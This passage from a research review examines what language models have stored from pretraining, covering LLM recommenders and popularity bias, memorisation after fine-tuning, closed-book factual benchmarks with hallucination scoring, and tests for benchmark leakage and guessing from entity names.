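Some of these co-preferences may be impossible to learn from general text because they differ between platforms. A recommender trained on MovieLens ratings did better than chance on the Reddit requests but clearly worse than one trained on Reddit. GPT-4 leads on Reddit because nearly 13,000 of the films there are recommended at most three times, which is too few for a trained system to learn from.

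These models are all several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (Hu, 2025) describes a somewhat newer benchmark, which found a similar division in models such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3. They were good at predicting the brand, director or other attributes of a user's next choice (78%) and at identifying items that people buy or watch together (75%). They were poor at finding users with similar tastes (29%) and at matching users with items (13%). The tasks differ in difficulty, and the answers used to score user-item matching came from another neural network, so the 13% partly reflects disagreement with that network. The 75% suggests that models know something about which items people choose together, at least where this follows from what the items are for. Hu gives the example of people who buy an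 HDMI cable and then a USB extension cable.

### ChatGPT and conventional recommenders

Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison with conventional systems in *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, again using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They told the model to act as a recommender system and name 50 items for a user who likes the items in the prompt. With a plainer request, about 71% of the lists were too short or contained repeats. A program accepted a title if it was at least 90% similar to one in the catalogue. The table shows nDCG@10 on three datasets.

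| System | Facebook Books | Last.FM (music) | MovieLens (films) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 0.009 | 0.101 | 0.149 |
| Best system using genres or authors | 0.048 | 0.280 | 0.215 |
| Best collaborative filtering | 0.038 | 0.315 | 0.283 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.067 | 0.245 | 0.148 |
| GPT-4 | 0.093 | 0.283 | 0.182 |

GPT-4 was about twice as good as the best trained system on books, slightly behind on music and far behind on films. The amount of interaction data probably explains most of this. The book dataset has about 9 interactions per user, the music dataset 27 and the film dataset 70, and the trained systems learn co-preferences only from these interactions. PKGC's advantage over embedding models likewise grew when the graph provided less training data. GPT-4 may have memorised part of MovieLens, the film dataset, in pretraining, but it did worst there compared with the trained systems.

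GPT-4 also did better than the trained systems for users with at most ten interactions, scoring 0.054 against 0.035 on books and 0.141 against 0.079 on films. The film result means very little because the published precision figures imply there were only 13 such users.

GPT-4's recommendations were moderately diverse. Across all users, it recommended 1,004 of the 2,234 books and 553 of the 1,862 films, while the best collaborative system recommended 1,888 and 744. For music, GPT-4 recommended more of the catalogue than the collaborative system did, with 944 of the 1,507 items against 831.

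### Why popular items come up so often

Popularity bias is the tendency to recommend popular items even more often than their popularity justifies. He et al. found a clear case of this in GPT-4. *The Shawshank Redemption* made up about 5% of its recommendations on ReDIAL and 1.5% on Reddit, whereas no film made up more than about 2% of people's recommendations on ReDIAL or 0.3% on Reddit. GPT-4 favoured similar films on both datasets, which suggests that these favourites came from its pretraining text.

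Bayes' rule helps to explain the bias:

P(item | request) ∝ P(item) × P(request | item)

The probability a language model gives an item depends on how often people recommend the item and how well it fits the request. If the pretraining text recommends film A 100 times as often as film B, and B fits a request ten times better, A is still ten times as probable. If the model has stored little about B, it can't account for how well B fits, and the gap widens. A model that writes titles from memory may not produce B at all.

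How often items appear in the training text seems to affect how popular a model judges them to be. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, found a correlation of 0.795 between this frequency and the model's popularity judgments for a 32-billion-parameter model with public training data. Evidence that this leads models to make wrong choices is harder to interpret. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that wrong answers to multiple-choice questions went with more popular choices in every model family, but this was bound to happen because all three wrong options were more popular than the right one.

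Conventional recommenders have the same bias, since popular items dominate their training data too. Di Palma and colleagues measured how many interactions the recommended items had on average. For films, the figure was 96 for GPT-4, 100 for the best collaborative system, 182 for a list of the most popular items and 22 for random choice. For music, GPT-4's figure was a third lower than that of the best collaborative system. But this measure may understate GPT-4's bias, because it counts popularity only within the dataset. A book that is famous on the web but has few readers in the dataset would count as obscure.

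### Memorisation from fine-tuning on purchases

Developers now often fine-tune language models on interaction data, which should add co-preferences to the item knowledge already in the weights. To examine what such models learn, Kim, Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-4B on Amazon purchases of sports goods, toys and beauty products (*Memorization in LLM-Based Generative Recommendation*, June 2026). Each product had a title and a short identifier, such as the keywords "cycling, bicycle-parts, saddles, fixed-gear", and the model learned to write the identifier of a user's next purchase.

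The researchers looked for one-hop memorisation, in which a model recommends an item that directly followed one of the user's items in the training data. For example, if many people bought a shirt right after a football, the model recommends the shirt to anyone who bought the football. For each user, the researchers collected up to 50 of the items that most often came directly after the user's items, and counted how many of the model's top five recommendations were among them.

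Qwen repeated such successors more than TIGER, a recommender with the T5 architecture that starts from random weights. Model size didn't explain the difference, but pretraining might, since a copy of Qwen that started from random weights repeated far fewer successors, about as few as TIGER. Kim and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't establish pretraining as the cause. Such an effect would be surprising, because one might expect pretrained knowledge to make a model less dependent on its fine-tuning data. Perhaps pretraining on text makes it easier for a model to learn which product titles follow each other.

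People often buy the same things in the same order, so repeating successors isn't necessarily a fault. In a further test on toys, SASRec repeated them even more than a fine-tuned Qwen model did. But this repetition limits what the language model adds. In five of six comparisons, Qwen's relative gain over TIGER was larger for users whose next purchase was among the successors than for everyone else. The table shows Recall@10, here the share of users whose next purchase was among the top ten recommendations.

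| System | Sports | Toys | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 3.6% | 7.3% | 6.2% |
| TIGER | 4.1% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Products often bought close to the user's last two | 4.6% | 8.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen, fine-tuned on next purchases | 4.8% | 8.9% | 8.3% |
| Qwen, also fine-tuned on related products | 5.9% | 11.0% | 10.1% |

The method in the third row simply counts purchases, and it scores close to a fine-tuned language model with 4 billion parameters. In closed-book question answering, a system that copied the answer to the most similar training question did about as well as BART. In both cases, a good part of the fine-tuned model's score could have come from the fine-tuning data alone.

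For the last row, the researchers also trained Qwen to list products that people bought within a few steps of a given one, and products with similar descriptions. This reduced one-hop memorisation and raised Recall@5 by an average of 40% for users whose next purchase wasn't among the successors, and by 16% for the others. Training on similar descriptions alone raised Recall@10 on toys from 8.9% to 10.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning on purchases apparently left some of Qwen's item knowledge unused, because a model that could use it fully would already have connected one face cream with another and should have gained little from the descriptions. However, the extra training may also have helped Qwen to learn the catalogue's identifiers.

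## Tests of released models on factual questions without tools

Most of the models in the experiments so far are several years old, and many had help from fine-tuning data or from text in the prompt. In the tests in this section, released models answer factual questions without either kind of help, and they can't search or read documents. T5 also did closed-book question answering, but after fine-tuning on thousands of similar questions.

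The datasets used to test T5 no longer distinguish between the best models. GPT-4 could already answer most of their questions in 2023, which left later models little room to improve. Some of the remaining errors come from flaws in the datasets, which contain unanswerable questions and incomplete lists of reference answers. These flaws could easily account for a difference of a point or two between strong models.

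### How the newer tests are built

In 2024 OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions meant to be hard to answer but easy to grade. Each question is meant to have a single indisputable answer, and two people had to reach the same answer independently. GPT-4o answered 38% of the questions correctly. The score doesn't estimate what share of all facts a model can state correctly, because OpenAI kept only questions that a GPT-4 model had got wrong at least once.

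SimpleQA contained wrong reference answers and near-duplicate questions, and some topics were heavily overrepresented. Researchers at Google cleaned it up in 2025 and published the remaining 1,000 questions as SimpleQA Verified. Google DeepMind's FACTS Parametric, also from 2025, has 2,104 questions, half of them private. All of them can be answered from Wikipedia. Nearly every language model is trained on Wikipedia, so when a model fails one of these questions, the answer was probably in its training data.

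*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, covers more specialised knowledge. It has 6,000 questions on 42 subjects in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. A program based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, such as official documentation, and revised or discarded the poor ones. For example, it narrowed a question about a court case that "addressed remoteness of damage in contract law" to a Privy Council case from 2020, because many cases fit the original description. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because that tests knowledge of a document and not of Python.

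To make sure the questions were hard enough, the researchers also tried them on models from several companies. They acknowledge that GPT-5's wording might favour related models. Differences in training dates should matter little, since fewer than 2% of the questions first became answerable in 2025.

### Scoring models that can decline to answer

If a test counts only correct answers, a model should always guess, because a wrong answer scores the same as no answer. AA-Omniscience therefore penalises wrong answers, and its prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly.

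A second language model grades the answers. One question asks for the heat content of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partially correct because it lacks the required precision, 28.0 is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the three main scores are

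Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 30 wrongly, and declines the other 30. Its accuracy is 40%, its hallucination rate is 30/60 = 50%, and its index is 40 − 30 = 10. If it instead guesses on the 30 it declined and gets 9 right, its accuracy rises to 49%. But it now has 51 wrong answers, so its index falls to −2 and its hallucination rate rises to 100%.

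SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified penalize wrong answers less. They use an F-score that combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. In the example, these shares are 40/100 and 40/70, which gives an F-score of 47%. After the 30 extra guesses, 21 of them wrong, both shares are 49%, and so is the F-score. In this example, guessing raises the F-score whenever more than about 24% of the guesses are right, while it raises the Omniscience Index only when more than 50% are right.

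The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. A model that answers 90 questions correctly and 10 wrongly therefore has a rate of 100%, even though only 10% of its answers are wrong. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0% and an index of 0, and that index would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. The tested model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

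### From November 2025 to September 2026

The table shows four of the models tested at launch. "High" is an effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The index values marked "about" are calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | just above 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about −10 |
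| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about −6 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest share of correct answers, but GPT-5 guessed much more often when it lacked the answer. Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly less accurate but scored highest on the reliability index. Only Claude 4.1 Opus, Grok 4 and GPT-5.1 scored above zero on the index. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, answered less than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5 but still had a better index score.

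No model was best in every field. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science and mathematics. A single overall score can therefore be a poor guide to choosing a model for a task that depends on knowledge of one field, such as matching medical ontologies.

Accuracy improved quickly. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured 67.2% accuracy for Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort, 28 points above the best result at launch. The firm had published 600 of the 6,000 questions in 2025, so later models could have trained on them. But memorising all 600 would raise a score of 39% by only about 6 points, so most of the improvement must have another cause.

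A small rise in accuracy can also come from more guessing. Claude Fable 5 had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%. Its successor, Fable 5.1, was 1.8 points more accurate, but its hallucination rate rose to 72.6%. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, and the index stayed level. The gain may reflect slightly more knowledge, or more attempts at questions on which the model had an even chance of being right.

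### The standing in late 2026

Artificial Analysis replaced the test in October 2026 with version 1.1, which it says has 3,000 questions. The firm removed the published questions and those that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. It also changed the grading model and renamed the index the Net Score. Scores on the two versions aren't comparable, and most models score lower on the new one.

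In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy and GPT-6.2 Astra the second highest. The text of Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives this order without percentages. The previous leader, Fable 5.1, scored 68% on the new version. If the November ranking still included it, both newer models must have scored at least about that.

The table combines that article's figures with the standings before the two November releases, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and the rate for Claude Opus 5.5, from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The Net Score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones using this formula.

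| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net Score | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | about 69% | 46 | about 22 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | 48 | about 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | about 59% | 11% | 54 | about 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | – | 4% | – | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | – | 59% | – | – |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (max) | – | 55% | – | – |

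Other reports sometimes mix up the two Gemini models. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives Carbon a rate of 4.2%, but the firm's own list shows 4.2% for Argon and 11% for Carbon.

Results also depend on the effort setting, so a rate quoted without one is incomplete. The effect on accuracy can be small at the top of the range, where Fable 5.1 scored 68% at maximum effort and 67% one setting lower. The Fable models' scores may also include some answers from another model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5, Anthropic's safety system passed about 8% of the tasks in the firm's wider set of tests to Claude Opus 4.8. Most of these were scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience.

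The Gemini results show how much a company can change its models' responses to questions they can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) put Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucination rate at roughly 80% or higher, more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku. A year later, the rates for Google's two best models were 4% and 11%, though on a different set of questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) names fewer hallucinations as one of the two main reasons for that model's higher overall ranking.

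However, a model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. Near the end of the first version's run, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. Artificial Analysis listed Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model at the time.

Accuracy also depends on how readily a model answers, so it isn't a pure measure of stored knowledge. Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly, and it declined or only partly answered the other 37% or so. If it had guessed on these and been right a quarter of the time, its accuracy would have matched Fable 5.1's 68%. Forcing every model to answer would give a better estimate of what each can recall, though it would make the hallucination rate meaningless. Nobody has published such a test, so the gap between the two models could reflect a difference in knowledge, in caution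 or in both.

### Accuracy and model size

Companies publish the size of their open-weight models, which anyone can download, but rarely the size of their other models. Among the open-weight models, Jackson and colleagues found a clear positive association between accuracy and the number of parameters. At launch, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1, two of the largest, had the highest accuracy. Artificial Analysis still described the relationship as strong in June 2026. In earlier tests, larger versions of T5 and GPT-3 also answered more questions without documents.

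The T5 results are better evidence that size itself matters, because all the T5 models had the same kind of training. Open-weight models from different companies also differ in their data, their age and how much they reason before answering, and companies usually train larger networks on more text. The association with size among these models fits the idea that more weights can hold more facts, but some of it may come from better training.

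Size was much less useful for predicting the index. Llama 3.1 405B had a higher index than the larger Kimi K2 models because its hallucination rate was only 51%. Two of Nvidia's models, with 9 billion and 49 billion parameters, also had a higher index than others of similar or larger size. Whether a model declines questions it can't answer correctly seems to depend more on how a company trains it than on how many facts it can hold.

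A model that has stored relatively few facts can still be useful if it can detect which facts it lacks, because it can then search for them. Jackson and colleagues suggest Claude 4.5 Haiku as an example. They also point out that a model needs some stored knowledge to search well. One that doesn't recognise an abbreviation may look up the wrong thing. In an example from the launch announcement, a model asked about an "MCP query" searches for "Multi Client Persistence" when the user clearly means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools.

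### Disputed facts and unexplained errors

All these tests assume that each question has one right answer, and AA-Omniscience removed or rewrote questions that didn't. This excludes cases where the few existing sources disagree, which are common for rare facts. ElephantBench, released in August 2026, tests models on rare facts with several documented accounts.

Suppose one local history dates a bridge to 1840 and another to 1843. A test with a single reference answer would mark one date wrong, even if the model had learned it from a real source. Asking what the different histories say can distinguish a model that has learned only one account from a model that has learned both. This matters when a system fills a gap in a knowledge graph from a model's memory, because the system would normally enter one date without noting that sources disagree.

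A wrong answer on any of these tests doesn't show why the model failed. The fact may have been missing from its training data, or the model may have failed to store it, or stored it but failed to recall it. FACTS Parametric uses Wikipedia, which makes the first explanation unlikely, but it can't distinguish between the other two. AA-Omniscience draws on specialised publications that some models may never have seen, so all three explanations remain possible.

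Declined questions are just as hard to interpret. The AA-Omniscience grading instructions include an example question about who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment, a puzzle about what counts as knowledge. The model replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The correct answer is Ginet. The grader has to mark the question as not attempted, even though the model had clearly stored some link between Ginet and the thought experiment.

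## Checks for memorised test data and guessing from names

A right answer can be hard to interpret, because the model may have seen the test item in pretraining or guessed from a name. Developers can search their training data for test items, as OpenAI did for GPT-3. Most companies keep their training data secret, so outside researchers have to look for signs in a model's behaviour that it has seen the test items.

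| Task | Check | What it can rule out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Leave out questions that overlap with the corpus | That word-for-word copies explain the score | Paraphrases or translations in the corpus |
| Graph completion | Measure how easily the model predicts the entity descriptions | Very little without unseen texts for comparison | Ordinary skill at predicting definitions |
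| Writing graph queries | Replace the graph's identifiers with invented ones | That the remaining right answers need memorised identifiers | Memory of facts under their names |
| Ontology alignment | Ask about pairs of identifiers without names | That the model can recite the answer key | Memory of the synonym lists behind the key |
| Recommendation | Ask the model for the dataset's records | Very little, since another prompt may succeed | Records that the prompt failed to elicit |

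### Predictable definitions in WordNet

Text-based completion systems do unusually well on WN18RR, the graph made from WordNet. Li, Ding and Xie (2025), in *DuetGraph*, suspected that BERT had already seen WordNet's definitions in pretraining. Their own system, which reads no text, beats SimKGC on FB15k-237, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.453 against 0.336, but loses to it on WN18RR, with 0.593 against 0.666. Leakage would help excuse that loss, so they had a reason to favour this explanation.

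Their check assumes that a text contains few surprises for a model that has seen it before. For each definition, they took the share ε of tokens to which BERT gave the lowest probabilities and averaged the logarithms of those probabilities:

score(x) = (1/|M|) Σ log p(xᵢ | context), summed over the tokens xᵢ in M

Here M is the set of least probable tokens. If the score exceeds a threshold, the definition counts as seen. For a definition of 20 tokens and an ε of 10%, M contains two tokens. If BERT gives them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.05, the score is (−3.91 − 3.00)/2 = −3.45. The definition would count as seen with a threshold of −4 but not with one of −3.

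By this measure, BERT had seen 70.1% of the definitions when ε was 10%, and 77.5% when it was 20%. Li and colleagues conclude that there is "significant potential for data leakage".

The figures are weak evidence that BERT saw the definitions in pretraining. Definitions tend to follow stock patterns, such as "a person who" or "the act of", and BERT can use the words on both sides of a hidden token, so it may predict a definition well without having seen it. Measuring the same score on newly written definitions would show how often this happens. The result also depends heavily on the threshold. With a fixed threshold, a larger ε can only raise the share of definitions that count as seen, because each added token is more probable than those already in M. But the reported share fell from 82.6% to 81.9% when ε went from 50% to 60%, so the threshold or something else must have changed. BERT's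 pretraining text, Wikipedia and a collection of books, is unlikely to have contained 70% of WordNet's definitions word for word.

Even if the estimate were right, it wouldn't explain much, because SimKGC receives the definitions as input and so gains little from having memorised them. Memorised links between words, such as the one from "banknote" to "money", would be a more serious problem, and this check doesn't cover them.

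### Three kinds of memory for a knowledge graph

In *Protoknowledge Shapes Behaviour of LLMs in Downstream Tasks*, Ranaldi, Zugarini and colleagues (2025) tested models' memory of the knowledge graph itself. Protoknowledge is their term for what a model absorbed from a knowledge graph in pretraining and can reuse for a task without further training. They distinguished three forms and tested each on Wikidata or on DBpedia, a knowledge graph extracted from Wikipedia.

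| Form | What the model has to do | Example | GPT-4's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Connect a name with its identifier | "Moon" and Q405 | 107 of 200 very common Wikidata entities |
| Hierarchical | Name the class above a given class | Politician, Person | 94.4% of the 36 subclasses of Person in DBpedia |
| Topological | Complete a triple that has one entity missing | (Alan Turing, born in, ?) | 27.3% on Wikidata, 59.0% on DBpedia |

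The lexical test gives the clearest evidence of memory, because nothing about the Moon suggests the number 405. This memory mostly covers popular entities, as Llama-3-70B got 45 of the 200 common entities right but only 24 of 1,000 randomly chosen ones. The hierarchical test is easier to pass without having seen DBpedia, since anyone who knows what a politician is can guess that the class above it is Person. In the topological test, GPT-4 did better on DBpedia than on Wikidata, probably because DBpedia's identifiers contain the entity's name, whereas Wikidata required it to produce an arbitrary number as well as know the fact.

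Ranaldi and colleagues then examined whether these kinds of memory help a model write queries in SPARQL, the standard language for searching such graphs. They gave the models questions from the QALD-9 benchmark and compared the results of the models' queries with those of the reference queries. The table shows F-scores in per cent on the Wikidata version.

| What the prompt supplied | GPT-4 | Llama-3.1 70B | GPT-3.5 |
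|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant identifiers with names | 62.7 | 56.3 | 23.8 |
| Relevant identifiers only | 58.0 | 47.7 | 20.7 |
| Neither | 25.1 | 13.4 | 3.7 |

GPT-4 lost less than 5 points without the names, which the researchers took as a sign of lexical memory. But Wikidata's identifiers begin with Q for entities and P for relations, so if a question needs one of each, a model can put them in the right places without knowing what they stand for. The scores in the last row are better evidence of memory, because the model had to produce the identifiers itself.

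The researchers also checked individual queries to relate memory to success more directly. GPT-4 passed the lexical test on the items involved in 41 of its 50 correct queries in the version without names, and it passed the hierarchical test for 40 of its 43 correct queries on DBpedia. These counts don't show that memory caused the success, because they leave out how often GPT-4 passed the memory test and still wrote a wrong query. The lexical count also excludes the less popular half of the items, and both tests are easier for popular items.

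For topological memory, the researchers counted failures as well as passes. When the prompt supplied no identifiers, a model usually passed both tests or failed both. Chance alone could produce this. If a model passed each test independently a quarter of the time, it would pass both in 1/16 of cases and fail both in 9/16, so the results would match 62.5% of the time. GPT-4's scores on Wikidata were close to a quarter on both tests.

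### Wikidata identifiers behind a mask

*SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs* (Gashkov, Perevalov and colleagues, 2025) ran a more direct test on 11 open models by hiding the identifiers. To answer "Who developed Skype?", a query needs the Wikidata identifiers Q40984 for Skype and P178 for "developer". One version of the prompt contained only the question, and another added these identifiers with their names. A masked version gave the names with random numbers instead and didn't mention Wikidata. A program could later turn the random numbers back into the real identifiers.

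The table gives the share of correct queries on QALD-9-plus, a newer edition of the same benchmark.

| Model | Question only | Real identifiers | Masked identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 6% | 61% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1% | 56% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3% | 40% | 35% |

Masking reduced all three scores, but most of the correct answers remained, so these models could write many of the queries without familiar identifiers. The models are also unlikely to have memorised the benchmark's reference queries, because they should then have recalled many of them from the question alone, and the scores in the first column are low.

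The errors show that the models had memorised parts of Wikidata. In one query for the masked graph, a model wrote P2067, Wikidata's identifier for mass, though the prompt didn't contain that identifier. For eight of the 11 models, such identifiers appeared at a rate of 27% to 32% on QALD-9-plus. That rate includes both correct and wrong identifiers, so it doesn't measure how accurately the models had memorised Wikidata.

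Gashkov and colleagues also tested the models on MCWQ, a little-used benchmark. With real identifiers, the best model answered only 15% of the questions correctly, and with masked identifiers no model got more than two of 155 right. The researchers attribute the difference between these results and those on QALD-9-plus to memorisation. Scores hardly changed when GPT-4o rewrote the clumsier questions, so bad wording wasn't the main problem. However, many MCWQ questions combine several conditions, and rewriting them doesn't shorten the queries they require. The comparison therefore can't show whether the models did worse because the questions were unfamiliar or because they were harder.

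### Ontology identifiers without their names

In ontology alignment, the answer key is a public file of identifier pairs. Lushnei and colleagues, who used language models to judge LogMap's uncertain mappings, tested whether a model had memorised this file for the NCIT–DOID disease task. They asked it whether two identifiers were equivalent, without giving names, synonyms or parent classes. Youden's index was about 0.01, hardly better than guessing, compared with 0.546 for Gemini 2.5 Flash when the questions included names and synonyms.

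This is good evidence against a model being able to recite the answer key, at least for one of the nine tasks, but weaker evidence that the key was absent from the pretraining data. A model might answer "False" to every question about two meaningless codes, which would give an index of exactly 0 whatever it has stored. Asking it to choose between a true pair and a false one would avoid this problem. Models are also poor at recalling arbitrary identifiers, as Llama-3-70B's 24 correct answers out of 1,000 suggest.

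The test also can't detect whether a model has memorised Mondo or UMLS, the sources of the answer key, which list names from many vocabularies for the same disease or drug. A model that had learned from such a list that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are the same would do well when the question contained the names and fail when it contained only codes. Lushnei and colleagues found this pattern, but a model with good medical knowledge from textbooks would produce it too.

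They argue that their comparison of models remains valid even if some leakage occurred, because all the models faced the same conditions. However, the models answered the same questions after training on different data, and one may have seen more of UMLS than another. They also recommend creating new tasks with reference alignments that stay secret, which would solve the problem.

### Records from MovieLens

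The most direct tests are in recommendation, where researchers ask a model to reproduce the dataset. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Benchmark Leakage Trap* that exposure to benchmark data can inflate the scores of recommenders based on language models. MovieLens-1M is an obvious candidate for leakage because it is public and was the most frequently used dataset in recent papers at two leading conferences.

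Di Palma, Merra and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?*, instructed nine models to act as the MovieLens-1M dataset and gave them a few example records. They ran three tests:

- Given a film's number, the model had to return its exact title.
- Given a user's number, it had to return the user's gender, age group, occupation and postcode.
- Given a user and one film that the user had rated, it had to return the next film in that user's record.

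The table gives the share of records that six of the models reproduced.

| Model | Films (3,883) | Users (6,040) | Ratings (1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.76% | 16.52% | 9.37% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.47% | 17.38% | 8.92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.47% | 13.34% | 7.17% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.09% | 15.30% | 8.32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.65% | 5.84% | 2.08% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.93% | 10.98% | 6.49% |

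(The average of the three rates for Llama 3.1 405B is 12.9%. That average isn't comparable with GPT-4o's 80.76%, which is for films alone.)

The result for films is convincing evidence that GPT-4o had seen MovieLens's list of films. The films' numbers are arbitrary, so the model could hardly have matched four fifths of them with the right titles otherwise. But the list doesn't show which films each user liked, so only memorised ratings would reveal the answers to a recommendation test.

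The evidence for memorised ratings is much less clear. Larger models usually memorise more, yet the smallest Llama reproduced more users and ratings than Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025) reports a similar test in which the model saw all of a user's ratings except the last and had to supply it. An 8-billion-parameter Llama succeeded in about 0.03% of cases, Mistral in 0.18% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 120 billion parameters in 0.22%. If the test covered all 6,040 users, these rates amount to between two and 13 users. The same models showed no measurable memory of the study's book and beauty datasets.

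A later study, which shares some authors with the first, also failed to find the users and ratings. In *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data*, Colacicco, Guida and colleagues (2026) replaced the handwritten prompt with an automatic search. A language model wrote 100 candidate prompts, a program scored each by how many records it extracted, and the best prompts served as examples for the next round. The table compares the highest rates from this search with the earlier rates.

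| Model | Films, handwritten prompt | Films, automatic search | Ratings, handwritten prompt | Ratings, automatic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.93% | 18.1% | 6.49% | under 0.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.68% | 26% | 6.22% | under 0.1% |

The rates for users also fell, from 11% and 13% to below 0.1%. A better prompt extracted roughly ten times as many films, so a low rate from a single prompt is poor evidence that a model has memorised little. The same search recovered almost no users or ratings, which is strange because both studies required an exact match. Colacicco and colleagues suggest that models handle strings of digits badly because they split the strings into pieces, but this doesn't explain why the handwritten prompt worked. Until someone resolves the conflict, the figures of 6% to 9% for ratings are doubtful.

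The researchers also looked for signs of memorisation in the model's internal activations. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads these activations, to separate true statements such as "The movie Toy Story is in MovieLens-1M" from false ones with invented titles such as "Storymanji". The probe was 92% accurate, and an improved version reached 94%. On users and ratings, both probes were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Colacicco and colleagues acknowledge that the result for films may only show that the model distinguishes real films from invented ones. Real films that aren't in MovieLens would have made a better control.

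Di Palma and colleagues report that models which reproduced more of the dataset also gave better recommendations. Stronger models tend to do better at both, so the correlation doesn't show that leakage raised the scores.

### What a name gives away

A model can also answer correctly without having seen the fact or the test. BERT might guess, for example, that a person with an Italian-sounding name speaks Italian. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze raised this objection to the LAMA results in *BERT is Not a Knowledge Base (Yet)* (2019). When they removed facts that were easy to guess from names, BERT's precision dropped sharply.

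Such a guess relies on knowledge from pretraining about which names are common in which countries, not on knowledge about the person, so it fails for someone with an Italian name who grew up speaking French. A system that fills gaps in a knowledge graph this way would be right fairly often but would get most of the exceptions wrong.

Replacing names can show how much a model relies on them, but the effect also depends on what else is in the prompt. *KG-LLM-Bench* (Markowitz, Galiya and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models small graphs about historical countries, each with 200 triples, and asked questions such as how many diplomatic relations Uruguay has. Replacing the countries' names with invented ones changed the overall result by only 0.2%. The models may still have stored facts about Uruguay, but recalling the true number of relations would have led to a wrong answer, because the right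 answer was the number in the supplied graph, which was only a sample.

However, replacing names can lower a model's scores even when the prompt contains the answer. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) replaced names in 11 benchmarks with numbered placeholders. Every "London" in a text became the same numbered location, and placeholders in the answers were changed back before scoring. Scores generally fell by less than 5 points on two tests of science and common sense, but by 22 to 47 points on RGB, a benchmark that supplies documents to answer from.

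Deußer and colleagues think RGB depends on specific information about entities, but damage to the text could also explain their result. Their software finds about 91% of names, so it may replace a name in a document and miss it in the question, which would break the connection between the two. Markowitz and colleagues replaced names within a structured graph, where a program can do so consistently.

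Replacing names with placeholders can even raise scores. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, all five models did at least as well with placeholders as with real names. The researchers suggest that placeholders keep a model from recalling false associations, which would mean that these associations had lowered the original scores.

A drop after name replacement isn't always due to lost familiarity either. Efeoglu and Paschke (2026), in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, asked models to choose the relation between two people or things in a sentence, such as one about Niels Bohr and his son Aage. They tested the models with the original names, invented names such as "Devin Rodriguez", and the letters XXX and YYY. In one setting, Qwen2.5-7B's F-score fell from 69.6% to 14.4% with invented names but only to 53.4% with letters. The letters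 are at least as unfamiliar as the invented names, so lost familiarity doesn't explain why the invented names lowered the score more.

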